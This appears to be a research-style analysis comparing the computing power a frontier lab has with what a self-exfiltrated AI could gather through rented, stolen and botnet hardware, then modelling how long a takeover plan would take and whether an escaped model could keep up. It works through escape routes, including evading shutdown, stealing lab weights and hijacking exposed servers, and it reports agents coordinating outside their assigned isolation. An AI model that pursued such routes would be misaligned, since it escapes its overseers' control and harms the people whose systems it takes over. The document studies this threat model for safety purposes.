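With the threefold gain that SemiAnalysis measured for 72-accelerator racks, a lab could run about 19 copies of the large model per H100-equivalent. The very large model needs about ten times as much computing power per token, so each H100-equivalent would run about two copies. The table applies these rates to the three labs' fleets at the end of 2025, assuming Anthropic used 40% of its hardware for inference.

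| Lab, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents (90% range) | For inference | Copies of the large model | Copies of the very large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25 to 2.19 million) | 870,000 | 17 million | 1.7 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01 to 2.55 million) | 580,000 | 11 million | 1.1 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84 to 1.72 million) | 480,000 | 9 million | 0.9 million |

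These are upper limits in one respect, because every lab divides its inference capacity among several models. The Anthropic row is probably also too high, because about half of Anthropic's fleet, by power, consisted of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which are only about as energy-efficient as chips of the H100's generation. But the table leaves out the copies of OpenAI's models that Microsoft runs for its own customers, and including them could increase OpenAI's hardware by as much as 25%.

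If OpenAI now has 7 million H100-equivalents and still uses half for inference, it could run about 67 million copies of the large model or 6.7 million of the very large one.

Epoch AI calculated how many tokens per second Kimi K2.6 could produce on all 3.4 million GB200s and GB300s that existed at the end of 2025. If each copy produces 35 tokens per second, its results imply 570 million copies with 8,000 tokens of input per request, 170 million with 25,000, and 14 million with 128,000. OpenAI's 3.5 million H100-equivalents for inference would be about 40% of that computing power, enough for 230 million, 70 million or 6 million copies respectively.

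The estimate of 67 million is therefore close to the middle setting, which is reasonable for agents. Requests average about 27,000 input tokens in the recorded coding sessions used for Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), a test of how many agents a system can serve.

### The million copies in AI 2027

The best-known estimate of this kind comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in April 2025. Its supplement *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projected that by the end of 2027 a leading lab would be able to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking at 500 words per second, or 50 times human speed.

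The copies would use 6% of the lab's computing power. Dean expected the lab to have about 15 million H100-equivalents by then and to use most of them for experiments, training, and generating training data. The quarterly projections are somewhat lower than the headline figure, rising from 300,000 copies producing 230 tokens per second each in early 2027 to 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second each in the last quarter. Over the same period, the model shrinks from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion as the lab finds ways to get the same ability from a smaller model.

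Much of the speed comes from a chip that Dean expected the lab to design with AI's help. It would have the arithmetic speed of 100 H100s, the memory bandwidth of 200, and 17.8 TB of memory, enough to hold the 10-trillion-parameter model at 4 bits. A thousand of these chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each, or 1,000 copies 30 times as fast, at 1,350 tokens per second each. Dean assumed the lab would choose a setting between these extremes.

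The hardware forecast has been fairly accurate so far. Dean expected 18 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, and there were about 20 million. Dean also forecast that the leading lab would have 7 million in early 2027, which OpenAI probably has now. Six percent of that would run about 800,000 copies of the very large model on current racks, each at about 32 tokens per second. That is more copies than Dean projected for the quarter, but their total output would be less than 40% of what Dean projected.

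The early-2027 projection looks too high even for the hypothetical chips, because Dean calculated speeds from memory bandwidth alone. A model with 10 trillion active parameters needs about 20 trillion operations per token. At that rate, 300,000 copies producing 230 tokens per second would need 1.7 times the chips' peak 8-bit arithmetic. Calculating with 4-bit numbers could double the peak, but real systems reach only about 65% of their peak, which would still be too little. The late-2027 projection is more plausible, since the smaller model would need only about half of the 8-bit peak.

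A 10-trillion-parameter model needs at least 72 H100s even to run one copy, so far fewer places could run it than one participant's estimate in an online discussion of the scenario suggests. The participant reasoned that if a lab with 15% of the world's AI chips could run a million copies, a server with one ten-millionth of the chips, now about four H100s, could run one. But the lab's copies share instances, and even a single copy needs a whole instance.

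### Three cases outside the lab

The amounts found for renting, theft and home computers can be combined into a low, a middle and a high case. They depend on these assumptions:

- The lab has 7 million H100-equivalents, uses half for inference, and runs only this model on them, at 19 copies per H100-equivalent.
- The escaped model rents B200 servers at $9.52 per accelerator-hour. It can renew its budget every month, and no provider closes its account.
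- In the middle case, it also holds 23 stolen servers with eight H200s each, from the rough estimate for exposed Ray servers. The high case has ten times as many. All of them are usable all the time, which is generous.
- The middle case includes a botnet of a million home computers and the high case one of ten million. In both, 0.3% of the computers have a large enough graphics card, for six hours a day.
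- Every server is full, and the weights are at 4 bits.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly rental budget | $56,000 | $1 million | $10 million |
| Rented B200 servers | 1 | 17 | 179 |
| Stolen H200 servers | 0 | 23 | 230 |
| H100-equivalents in those servers | 20 | 520 | 5,400 |
| Copies of the large model | 128 | 2,900 | 30,000 |
| Tokens per second, each | 32 | 29 to 32 | 29 to 32 |
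| Copies in the lab for each one outside | 525,000 | 23,000 | 2,200 |
| Small-model helpers on home computers | 0 | 3,750 | 37,500 |

The middle budget is $12 million a year, or 1.6% of the ransomware payments that the US Treasury counted for 2024. The high budget would equal 16% of those payments and pay for an order large enough that a provider would probably look closely at the customer. The high case is therefore near the top of what the evidence supports, though it is only about 0.01% of the world's running AI hardware. In the forum debate about blocking purchases, one participant doubted that rogue AIs could get as much as 5%, almost 400 times the share in the high case.

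The graphics cards in the middle case add the memory bandwidth of about 220 H100s. The hardware total excludes them because they run only helpers, not the escaped model.

The very large model does worse in every case. The low budget can't pay for even one instance running all month. If the rental money were spent on H100s instead, there would be about 100 copies in the middle case and about 1,100 in the high case, compared with 6.7 million in the lab. Stolen H200 servers would add copies only if five of them were linked together, and such groups are probably much rarer than single servers.

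Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter most:

| Input | Range | Change in outside copies | Change in the lab's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware the escaped model holds | Low case to high case | 240-fold | 240-fold |
| Input processed afresh for each request | 8,000 to 128,000 tokens | About 40-fold | Small, since the lab loses copies too |
| Speed of each copy | 32 to 91 tokens per second | 8-fold on B200s | Small, if the lab makes the same choice |
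| Lab's gain from using racks | None to 10-fold | None | 10-fold |
| Share of the lab's inference running this model | 10% to 100% | None | 10-fold |
| Lab's total hardware | 90% range for OpenAI | None | Less than 2-fold |

The escaped model's hardware affects this comparison far more than uncertainty about the lab's hardware does. For a given set of hardware, the number of copies depends most on how much text the server must process for each request. Software that reuses context memory poorly could reduce the number of copies more than losing half the servers would.

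The tenfold upper figure for racks comes from Epoch AI's model of inference, which includes drafting. An escaped model could use drafting too, so racks probably give the lab an advantage closer to the measured threefold.

### Why the gap in speed is smaller

In the middle case, the lab runs 23,000 times as many copies as the self-exfiltrated AI does, but each copy runs at about the same speed in both settings. The number of copies grows with the size of the whole fleet, while a copy's speed depends only on the hardware running its instance, so a lab can't speed up a copy by giving it the other million accelerators.

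A good rented server therefore comes close to ordinary commercial speeds. Artificial Analysis tests systems at 20, 60 and 180 tokens per second per agent, chosen to match the speeds that commercial services offer for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large open-weight model. A B200 server running 32 copies of Kimi K2.5 gives each copy 67 tokens per second, enough for the middle level. With only four copies, each gets 126, still short of the highest level.

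Racks and newer chips served more agents at a given speed in those tests, so the lab's better hardware increases its lead in the number of copies even when speeds are equal. Part of the measured difference between chip generations may come from software, because Nvidia supplied tuned settings for its newest systems, while Artificial Analysis prepared the settings for the H200.

The difference in speed can be much larger if the lab uses specialised hardware or if the self-exfiltrated model has to be spread over scattered machines.

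| Where the copy runs | Model | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's service, preview mode | Ergo | 2,200 |
| Amazon's service, standard mode | Ergo | Over 400 |
| One B200 server, 4 copies | Kimi K2.5 | 126 |
| One B200 server, 128 copies | Kimi K2.5 | 32 |
| Seven machines across the United States, with drafting | GLM-5.2 | About 30 |
| 25 gaming computers in different homes | Large reference model (calculated) | 0.95, or 3.2 with drafting |

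A copy on a full rented server is about 70 times slower than the fastest service in the table. A copy on the home computers is about 2,300 times slower, mostly because of network delays.

The fastest inference chips are hard to obtain in useful numbers. Dean describes one made by Cerebras that takes up an entire silicon wafer and has about 5,800 times the memory bandwidth of an H100. Its on-chip memory holds only 44 GB, and each chip costs $2 million to $3 million. The large model needs 500 GB, which would take 12 chips costing $24 million to $36 million. The very large model would need 114, costing at least $228 million. A lab can afford that for its most urgent work, but the middle case's entire rental budget for a year would buy no more than six chips.

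An escaped model could still give a few copies priority. In the middle case, it could run four fast copies on one of its 17 rented servers and keep the other 16 full, which would reduce its total of 2,900 copies by 124.

### When each task needs more reasoning

Counts of copies can also overstate how much work gets done. Many models now improve their answers by writing out long chains of reasoning first, which takes computing power. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Ord (2025) considers what happens if developers further improve models' abilities mainly by using more inference per task instead of training larger models.

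Dario Amodei estimated that the chips used to train a frontier model could run "millions" of copies of it. If each task needs 100 times more inference, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at once. According to Ord, this is roughly equivalent to running the same number of copies 100 times more slowly. Amodei put the speed of AI systems at 10 to 100 times that of humans, so a hundredfold slowdown would make them at best as fast as people and at worst ten times slower.

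The servers in the middle case produce about 7.9 billion tokens a day, enough to finish about 4,400 jobs of 1.8 million tokens each. If each job needed 100 times as many tokens, the servers would finish about 44 a day. The lab's output would fall by the same factor, so its relative lead would not change. But the lab would still have the equivalent of 670,000 of its original copies, while the AI in the low case would have the equivalent of about one.

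For the same reason, Ord argues that stealing weights becomes less valuable as models use more inference compute, because a thief who gets the weights free still has to pay to run them. An escaped model would have the same problem. It would also find it harder to earn enough to cover its costs if running a capable model cost more than hiring people to do the same work. However, a thief or an escaped model that needed excellent results on only a few tasks could still afford them. For example, a small number of copies could use most of their tokens to plan one important operation.

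Ruiloba Portilla (2026) found in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that models' scores levelled off as they used more tokens to reason, in every period studied. Models trained with less computing power also needed more tokens to reach the same score. Those trained with about a tenth of the computing power needed about 14 times as many tokens (1.6 million instead of 111,000) to score 70% on a set of hard science questions.

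An escaped model would gain less by switching to a smaller model if the smaller one needs more tokens for the same result. Suppose the large model had a tenth of the very large model's training compute. Its tokens cost about a tenth as much, but if it needs 14 times as many, each task costs 40% more and takes about 14 times as long if both models generate tokens at the same speed. The large model still has the advantage of fitting on one server.

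Smaller models may also benefit less from extra reasoning on difficult work. In Ruiloba Portilla's comparison of two open-weight models from OpenAI, the larger one gained about five times as much per additional token on a scientific programming test, but the smaller one gained more on a test of customer-service tasks. Hacking into unfamiliar servers and setting up software on them seems more like the programming test.

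### Falling inference costs

The cost of a given level of ability has been falling fast enough to offset much of this. Ruiloba Portilla found that the cost of reaching a given score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, fell by a median factor of 73 a year. Estimates for individual benchmarks vary widely, from a factor of 9 to a factor of 900 a year in an earlier Epoch AI study. At the median rate, falling costs would offset a hundredfold increase in inference per task within 13 months. At the slowest rate, this would take just over two years.

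An escaped model would get only part of this saving. Much of the decline comes from developers training smaller models that match older ones, which doesn't make the old weights cheaper to run. To benefit fully, the escaped model would have to train a smaller successor or switch to someone else's model.

An escaped model that kept its original weights would depend on better hardware and inference software to run more efficiently. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing power grew 2.6-fold. Capacity per H100-equivalent therefore rose about 1.8-fold, a useful gain but far less than 73-fold. Most of that gain requires newer chips, so a model that stayed on the same machines would miss most of it.

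The lab keeps adding hardware. If its inference fleet quadrupled again in 2027 while the middle case's servers stayed the same, the lab would run more than 90,000 copies for each one outside, up from 23,000. To keep the ratio from growing, the escaped model would have to quadruple its own fleet that year, from the equivalent of about 520 H100s to 2,100.

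## What fewer or slower copies do to the time a plan takes

Arguments that an AI could take over usually describe a long project. Copies of the model look for weak points in computer systems, make money and gain influence over people, and each success makes the next step easier. With fewer or slower copies, the project takes longer. A plan that would succeed in two weeks might fail if it took two years, because defenders keep fixing weaknesses, investigators keep finding the machines the copies run on, and labs keep releasing stronger models.

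### A formula for completion time

The time a plan takes is roughly

time = W × [s/v + (1 − s)/(v × N)] + E

W is the total work in copy-months, where one copy-month is what one copy does in a month at lab speed. A share s of that work must be done in sequence, because each step needs the result of the one before. N is the number of copies, v is each copy's speed relative to a copy in the lab, and E is the time spent waiting on outside events, such as a delivery or a person's reply.

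Suppose W is 1,000 and E is zero. At 32 tokens per second, 1,000 copy-months come to about 84 billion tokens. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) equate a researcher's working day with about 500,000 tokens, give or take a factor of ten. By that measure, the plan is about 670 person-years of work if the model is as good as the researcher.

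A lab runs 100,000 copies at full speed (v = 1), while an outside group runs 500 copies at half speed (v = 0.5). The lab therefore has 400 times as much capacity.

| Share done in sequence | Lab | Outside group | Outside time ÷ lab time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 hours | 4.0 months | 400 |
| 0.01% | 0.11 months | 4.2 months | 38 |
| 0.1% | 1.0 months | 6.0 months | 5.9 |
| 1% | 10 months | 24 months | 2.4 |
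| 10% | 100 months | 204 months | 2.0 |

If 1% of the work has to happen in order, that part takes ten copy-months, and the lab can't shorten it by using more of its 100,000 copies. Extra copies stop helping much once there are more than about 1/s of them, where s is the share of the work that has to happen in order. That is 100 copies at 1% and 10,000 at 0.01%. At 1%, the outside group already has more than 100 copies, so an unlimited number would cut its time only from 24 months to 20, while doubling the speed of each copy would cut it to 12.

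The lab's lead in copies is probably much larger than in this example, but its lead in speed may be smaller. In the middle case estimated earlier, the lab ran 23,000 times as many copies at about the same speed. It would finish the plan 4.4 times as fast if the sequential share were 0.01%, but only 3% faster if the share were 1%.

An escaped model could also run fewer copies of itself at a higher speed. Its 17 rented B200 servers could run 2,176 copies at 32 tokens per second each, or 272 copies at 91. If 1% of the work had to be done in sequence, using the 272 faster copies would shorten the plan from 10.5 months to 4.8. If only 0.01% did, using them would lengthen the plan from 0.6 months to 1.3.

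A lab with better hardware can finish sequential work much sooner. At 2,200 tokens per second, the fastest commercial speed for a model with a trillion parameters, ten copy-months of sequential work take between four and five days. On gaming computers in 25 homes, at 0.95 tokens per second, the same work takes 28 years. For plans with long chains of dependent steps, access to the fastest chips could matter more than the size of the fleet.

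Nobody has measured s for anything like a takeover plan. If s is 0.01%, the longest chain of dependent steps in 670 person-years of work takes one copy about three days, which seems short for a plan in which copies have to learn from what happens. If s is 1%, the chain takes one copy ten months of uninterrupted thinking, which seems long for a search through thousands of unrelated computer systems.

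### Waiting on the outside world

Running more copies does not shorten the wait for outside events. If both groups must also wait 12 months for such events, their times at a sequential share of 0.01% become 12.1 months for the lab and 16.2 months for the outside group. The outside group then takes 1.3 times as long as the lab instead of 38 times. With one month of waiting, it takes 4.7 times as long.

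The outside group still finishes 4.1 months after the lab in every case, because waiting adds the same amount to both times. If the two are racing for something only one can have, such as control of a particular system, a small ratio between their times does little to help the slower one.

The waits can also differ from one group to another. A group with more money can order from several suppliers at once, and a company with a legal identity can sign a contract that an escaped model would need a human to sign. Criminals, however, save time by not waiting for permits.

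### What happens when many agents work together

With v = 1 and E = 0, the formula is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers have used since the 1960s to predict how much faster a program runs on more processors. Unlike processors, though, AI agents sometimes misunderstand each other.

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested the law on teams of one to five agents. They gave each team 20 programming jobs and varied how many depended on one another. When they assigned the jobs in advance, the law worked well as an upper limit. Teams gained most when 18 of the 20 jobs were independent, and almost nothing when 16 depended on one another. The median speedup across all runs was 1.36. When the agents had to divide the work among themselves, it was 0.88, meaning the typical team took longer than a single agent. Agents overwrote each other's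 files and started jobs before the earlier ones were ready.

On the most sequential jobs, teams with assigned work also used an average of 5.8 times as many tokens as one agent and finished 1.13 times as fast. A lab might pay for the extra tokens to get a small gain in speed, but an escaped model that has to earn the money to rent its computing power would find that harder.

*SquidAgent* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found that existing parallel systems often run slower than one agent, partly because each worker has to rediscover information the coordinating agent already has. The paper's own system splits a task only where the time saved exceeds the added overhead, and it finished 2.6 times as fast as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Careful organization can therefore recover some of the lost speed, but a factor of 2.6 is far below the factor of hundreds that the formula allows.

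Teams can also do worse work than a single agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams on the same computing budget, in 260 configurations. The best teams scored 81% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, which is easy to split among agents. On planning tasks where each step limits the next, every kind of team scored between 39% and 70% lower. Errors spread more in teams whose members worked independently than in those with a coordinator that checked the results.

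Communication overhead rises with the size of the team. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2026 paper on teams that all run the same model, token use grew with the square of the number of agents, while performance rose to a peak and then fell. If that pattern continued, a team of 80 would use 64 times as many tokens as a team of 10. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) also found diminishing returns and proposed limiting which agents talk to each other.

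Most of these experiments used a handful of agents. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes larger ones, in which 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a computer game together. As the teams grew, a smaller share of the agents' code made it into the finished game, and the decline was steep for older models. Most newer models avoided conflicts by sharing few files. Only Sonnet 5, the most recent, both shared files and got most of its code accepted.

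The results were much better for finding software vulnerabilities, which an escaped model would have more reason to do. A group of 45 agents running Claude Mythos Preview used 27 million tokens to find 266 vulnerabilities, at a roughly constant rate. Agents that searched separately found 21 with 6.5 million tokens. About half of the group's finds were in code that the separate agents hadn't been told to search. In the code that both searched, they used a similar number of tokens per vulnerability. Cooperation therefore made the search little more efficient there, but it didn't cause the losses seen in the game experiment.

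Copies of one model also tend to have the same ideas, and extra copies add little when they all make the same mistake. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their branch of the code. In another test, agents competing for a limited system sent it 2.4 million job requests, of which it accepted 117. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a way to estimate how many members of a team contribute independent evidence, and allows for cases where that number cannot rise above a fixed limit.

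*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) adjusts Amdahl's law for such losses by multiplying the number of agents by an efficiency below one. If efficiency falls as teams grow, the lab's lead shrinks. But in the example with a sequential share of 0.01%, the lab's efficiency would have to fall below about 0.25% for the outside group to catch up, even if the outside group had no such losses. The lab could also avoid this drop in efficiency by putting fewer copies on the plan.

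Large groups of recent agents can organize themselves to some extent. According to Chan and colleagues, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. They were supposed to work in isolation but coordinated through a makeshift message board. The attack doesn't show how efficiently they worked.

The formula also assumes a fixed amount of work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) contrasts Amdahl's law with Gustafson's, under which more processors let people take on more work in the same time. A lab with 100,000 copies might not finish one plan much sooner than the outside group, but it could pursue hundreds of others at the same time. Defenders could use that extra capacity to check far more software for weaknesses than the outside group could attack.

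### Whether an escaped AI has to keep up

Some safety researchers think escaped AIs with roughly human abilities are an overrated threat because they would have much less hardware than the leading labs. To stay relevant, such an AI would have to improve as quickly as the labs with a tiny fraction of their computing power, while hiding from people trying to shut it down. Companies and governments would meanwhile be running millions of other AIs, many of them working on computer security. One researcher compares escaped AIs to North Korea's weapons program during an arms race between the United States and China, which would be a real problem but would fall further behind as the main competitors advanced.

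The rate of progress supports this. The best open-weight model is only about three months behind public closed models. If an outside group escaped with a newly released closed model and needed 4.2 months for its plan, anyone could probably download a model with similar scores before the group finished. Defenders would have access to better models.

But the argument relies on the better-resourced AIs being on the defenders' side. If the labs' own models had the same harmful aims as the escaped one, some of them might help it. The skeptics themselves think misaligned models that companies deliberately use for sensitive work are more dangerous than escaped ones, because they already have hardware to run on.

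Others reply that an escaped AI doesn't have to match the labs to do serious harm. If a cyberattack took 10 copy-months of work, 1% of which had to be done in sequence, the outside group in the example would need about a week and the lab about three days. The lab's 400-fold advantage in capacity would hardly matter to the victims. The harm would depend on whether the model was capable of the attack at all, and whether someone had fixed the weakness first.

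More capacity may not help defenders much if their work involves long waits. Chan and colleagues give the example of biology, where AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but viruses spread by themselves while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to each recipient. Suppose attack and defense each take 1,000 copy-months of work, 0.01% of which must be done in sequence, and the defenders also need six months for manufacturing. The lab would finish its defense after 6.1 months, almost two months after the outside group finished its attack.

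This reply is strong if the worry is serious harm, but weaker if it is takeover, because an AI trying to take over would have to keep winning after its first success, against governments and companies that had noticed it and could redirect much of their computing power to stopping it.

Another reply is that an escaped AI might have a long time. As long as some copies survived, it could wait for an opportunity, and a two-year plan would not be too slow if nobody stopped it in that time. This reply is stronger if governments slow down the labs, because the escaped AI's capabilities would then become outdated more slowly. But those governments could also restrict its access to hardware.

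An escaped AI could also gain computing power later. The formula keeps N constant, so it overestimates the time a plan would take a group that reinvests its income in more copies. If the outside group's 500 copies doubled every four months, the parallel part of the 1,000-copy-month plan would take three months instead of four. For a plan ten times as large, the parallel part would take 12 months instead of 40. Growth wouldn't shorten the sequential part.

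Catching up with a lab would take far longer. A fleet that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's fleets were expected to grow about fourfold in 2026. If both rates continued, the outside group would need almost nine years to close a 400-fold gap, and more than 14 years to close the 23,000-fold gap in the middle case. Few criminal businesses could grow that fast for that long without being noticed.

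Rising prices could slow this growth. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, discusses the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that computing power could become ten or more times as expensive in the coming years because AI companies will want so much of it. At ten times the current rent, $10 million a month would pay for about 18 B200 servers instead of 179. An AI that already owned its machines would be better off than one that rented them. AI work might also pay better if rents rose, which would offset part of the loss.

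### Improving itself outside a lab

To keep pace with the labs by its own efforts, an escaped AI would have to do AI research, which takes labor as well as computing power for experiments and training.

Labor might constrain the AI less than anything else. At 500,000 tokens per researcher-day, the middle case's 7.9 billion tokens a day equal the output of about 16,000 researchers, more than any frontier company employs. The true number could be ten times higher or lower, and it applies only if the model is as good at research as they are. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* predicts that labs will also have orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones soon after AI can do all of the work.

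Training would be much harder. Moonshot trained the original Kimi K2, from which K2.6 descends, on 15.5 trillion tokens. The model has 32 billion active parameters, so the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token gives a total of about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The middle case's hardware, equal to about 520 H100s, would take five and a half months to do this at 40% of its peak speed, and could run no copies during that time. The machines would also have to exchange data much faster than scattered servers normally can. The 3.5 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI uses for work other than inference could do the same arithmetic in little more than half an hour, if one training run could use them all.

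An escaped AI could avoid full training runs by fine-tuning its existing weights or writing better agent software, both of which need much less hardware. Chan and colleagues list this kind of improvement as a possibility, but they say it is unclear how far it can go.

Whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would block progress depends on how well labor can replace computing power. More researchers can choose experiments more carefully, but running the experiments still takes hardware. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which describes how readily one input can replace another. If the elasticity is above one, extra labor can make up for missing hardware, but if it is below one, hardware eventually limits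 progress, however many researchers there are.

Their two models gave opposite results. The first counted all research computing power equally and gave an elasticity of 2.58, so labor was a good substitute for computing power. The second counted how many experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its largest models, and gave −0.10. A negative elasticity isn't possible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

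The results differ because computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, while experiments near the size of the largest models became more expensive as those models grew. Neither estimate is solid, because both rest on 27 yearly observations and on the assumption that every lab's research computing power was always a third of its training computing power. Whitfill and Wu, who had to make that assumption, warn that it could badly distort the second result.

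If the first estimate is right, an escaped AI with thousands of capable copies could make real progress with small experiments. If the second is right, it could do very little to advance frontier models, because its whole fleet would have too little computing power for even one frontier-scale experiment. It could still work on small models, whose experiments need less computing power, but that would improve its smaller helper models more than itself.

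Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would speed up without any growth in human labor or training hardware. An escaped AI with a fixed fleet would be in roughly that position. They calculate that for progress to speed up, each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate of the actual increase per point since coding agents launched is 9%, though it has been rising. That estimate comes from engineers at companies with plenty of hardware, so the increase would probably be smaller outside those companies.

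Labs may therefore reach self-sustaining acceleration first, in which case an escaped AI would fall behind faster than the present rate of progress suggests. Chan and colleagues calculate that after AI takes over all research work, progress could become ten times as fast within about 18 months, if hardware and other bottlenecks don't limit it. Two of the three estimates behind that calculation are so uncertain that progress could slow down instead.

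Limits on parallel research would reduce the labs' advantage. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that the usual models of self-improvement leave out these limits. As an invented example, if progress rises with the square root of research effort, a lab with 10,000 times the outside group's effort would advance only 100 times as fast. The lab would still do in about four days what took the outsiders a year.

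Having less computing power can also reduce output more than proportionally. In an essay on why AI gets increasing returns from computing power, Epoch AI argues that a developer can use extra hardware both to run more copies and to train a better model. In the simplest version of its argument, doubling the computing power for both running and training quadruples output, and a group with a tenth as much for each produces a hundredth as much. A newly escaped model wouldn't face this extra loss at first, because its weights already contain the benefit of the lab's training. The loss would appear once the lab trained a successor and the escaped model couldn't.

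The AI might not need to train a better model itself. If it is good enough at hacking, it could try to steal a lab's newer weights, though it would have to defeat the lab's security from the outside. It could also download the best open-weight model every few months and stay close behind the public closed models without doing any research of its own, but the downloaded model might not share its goals.
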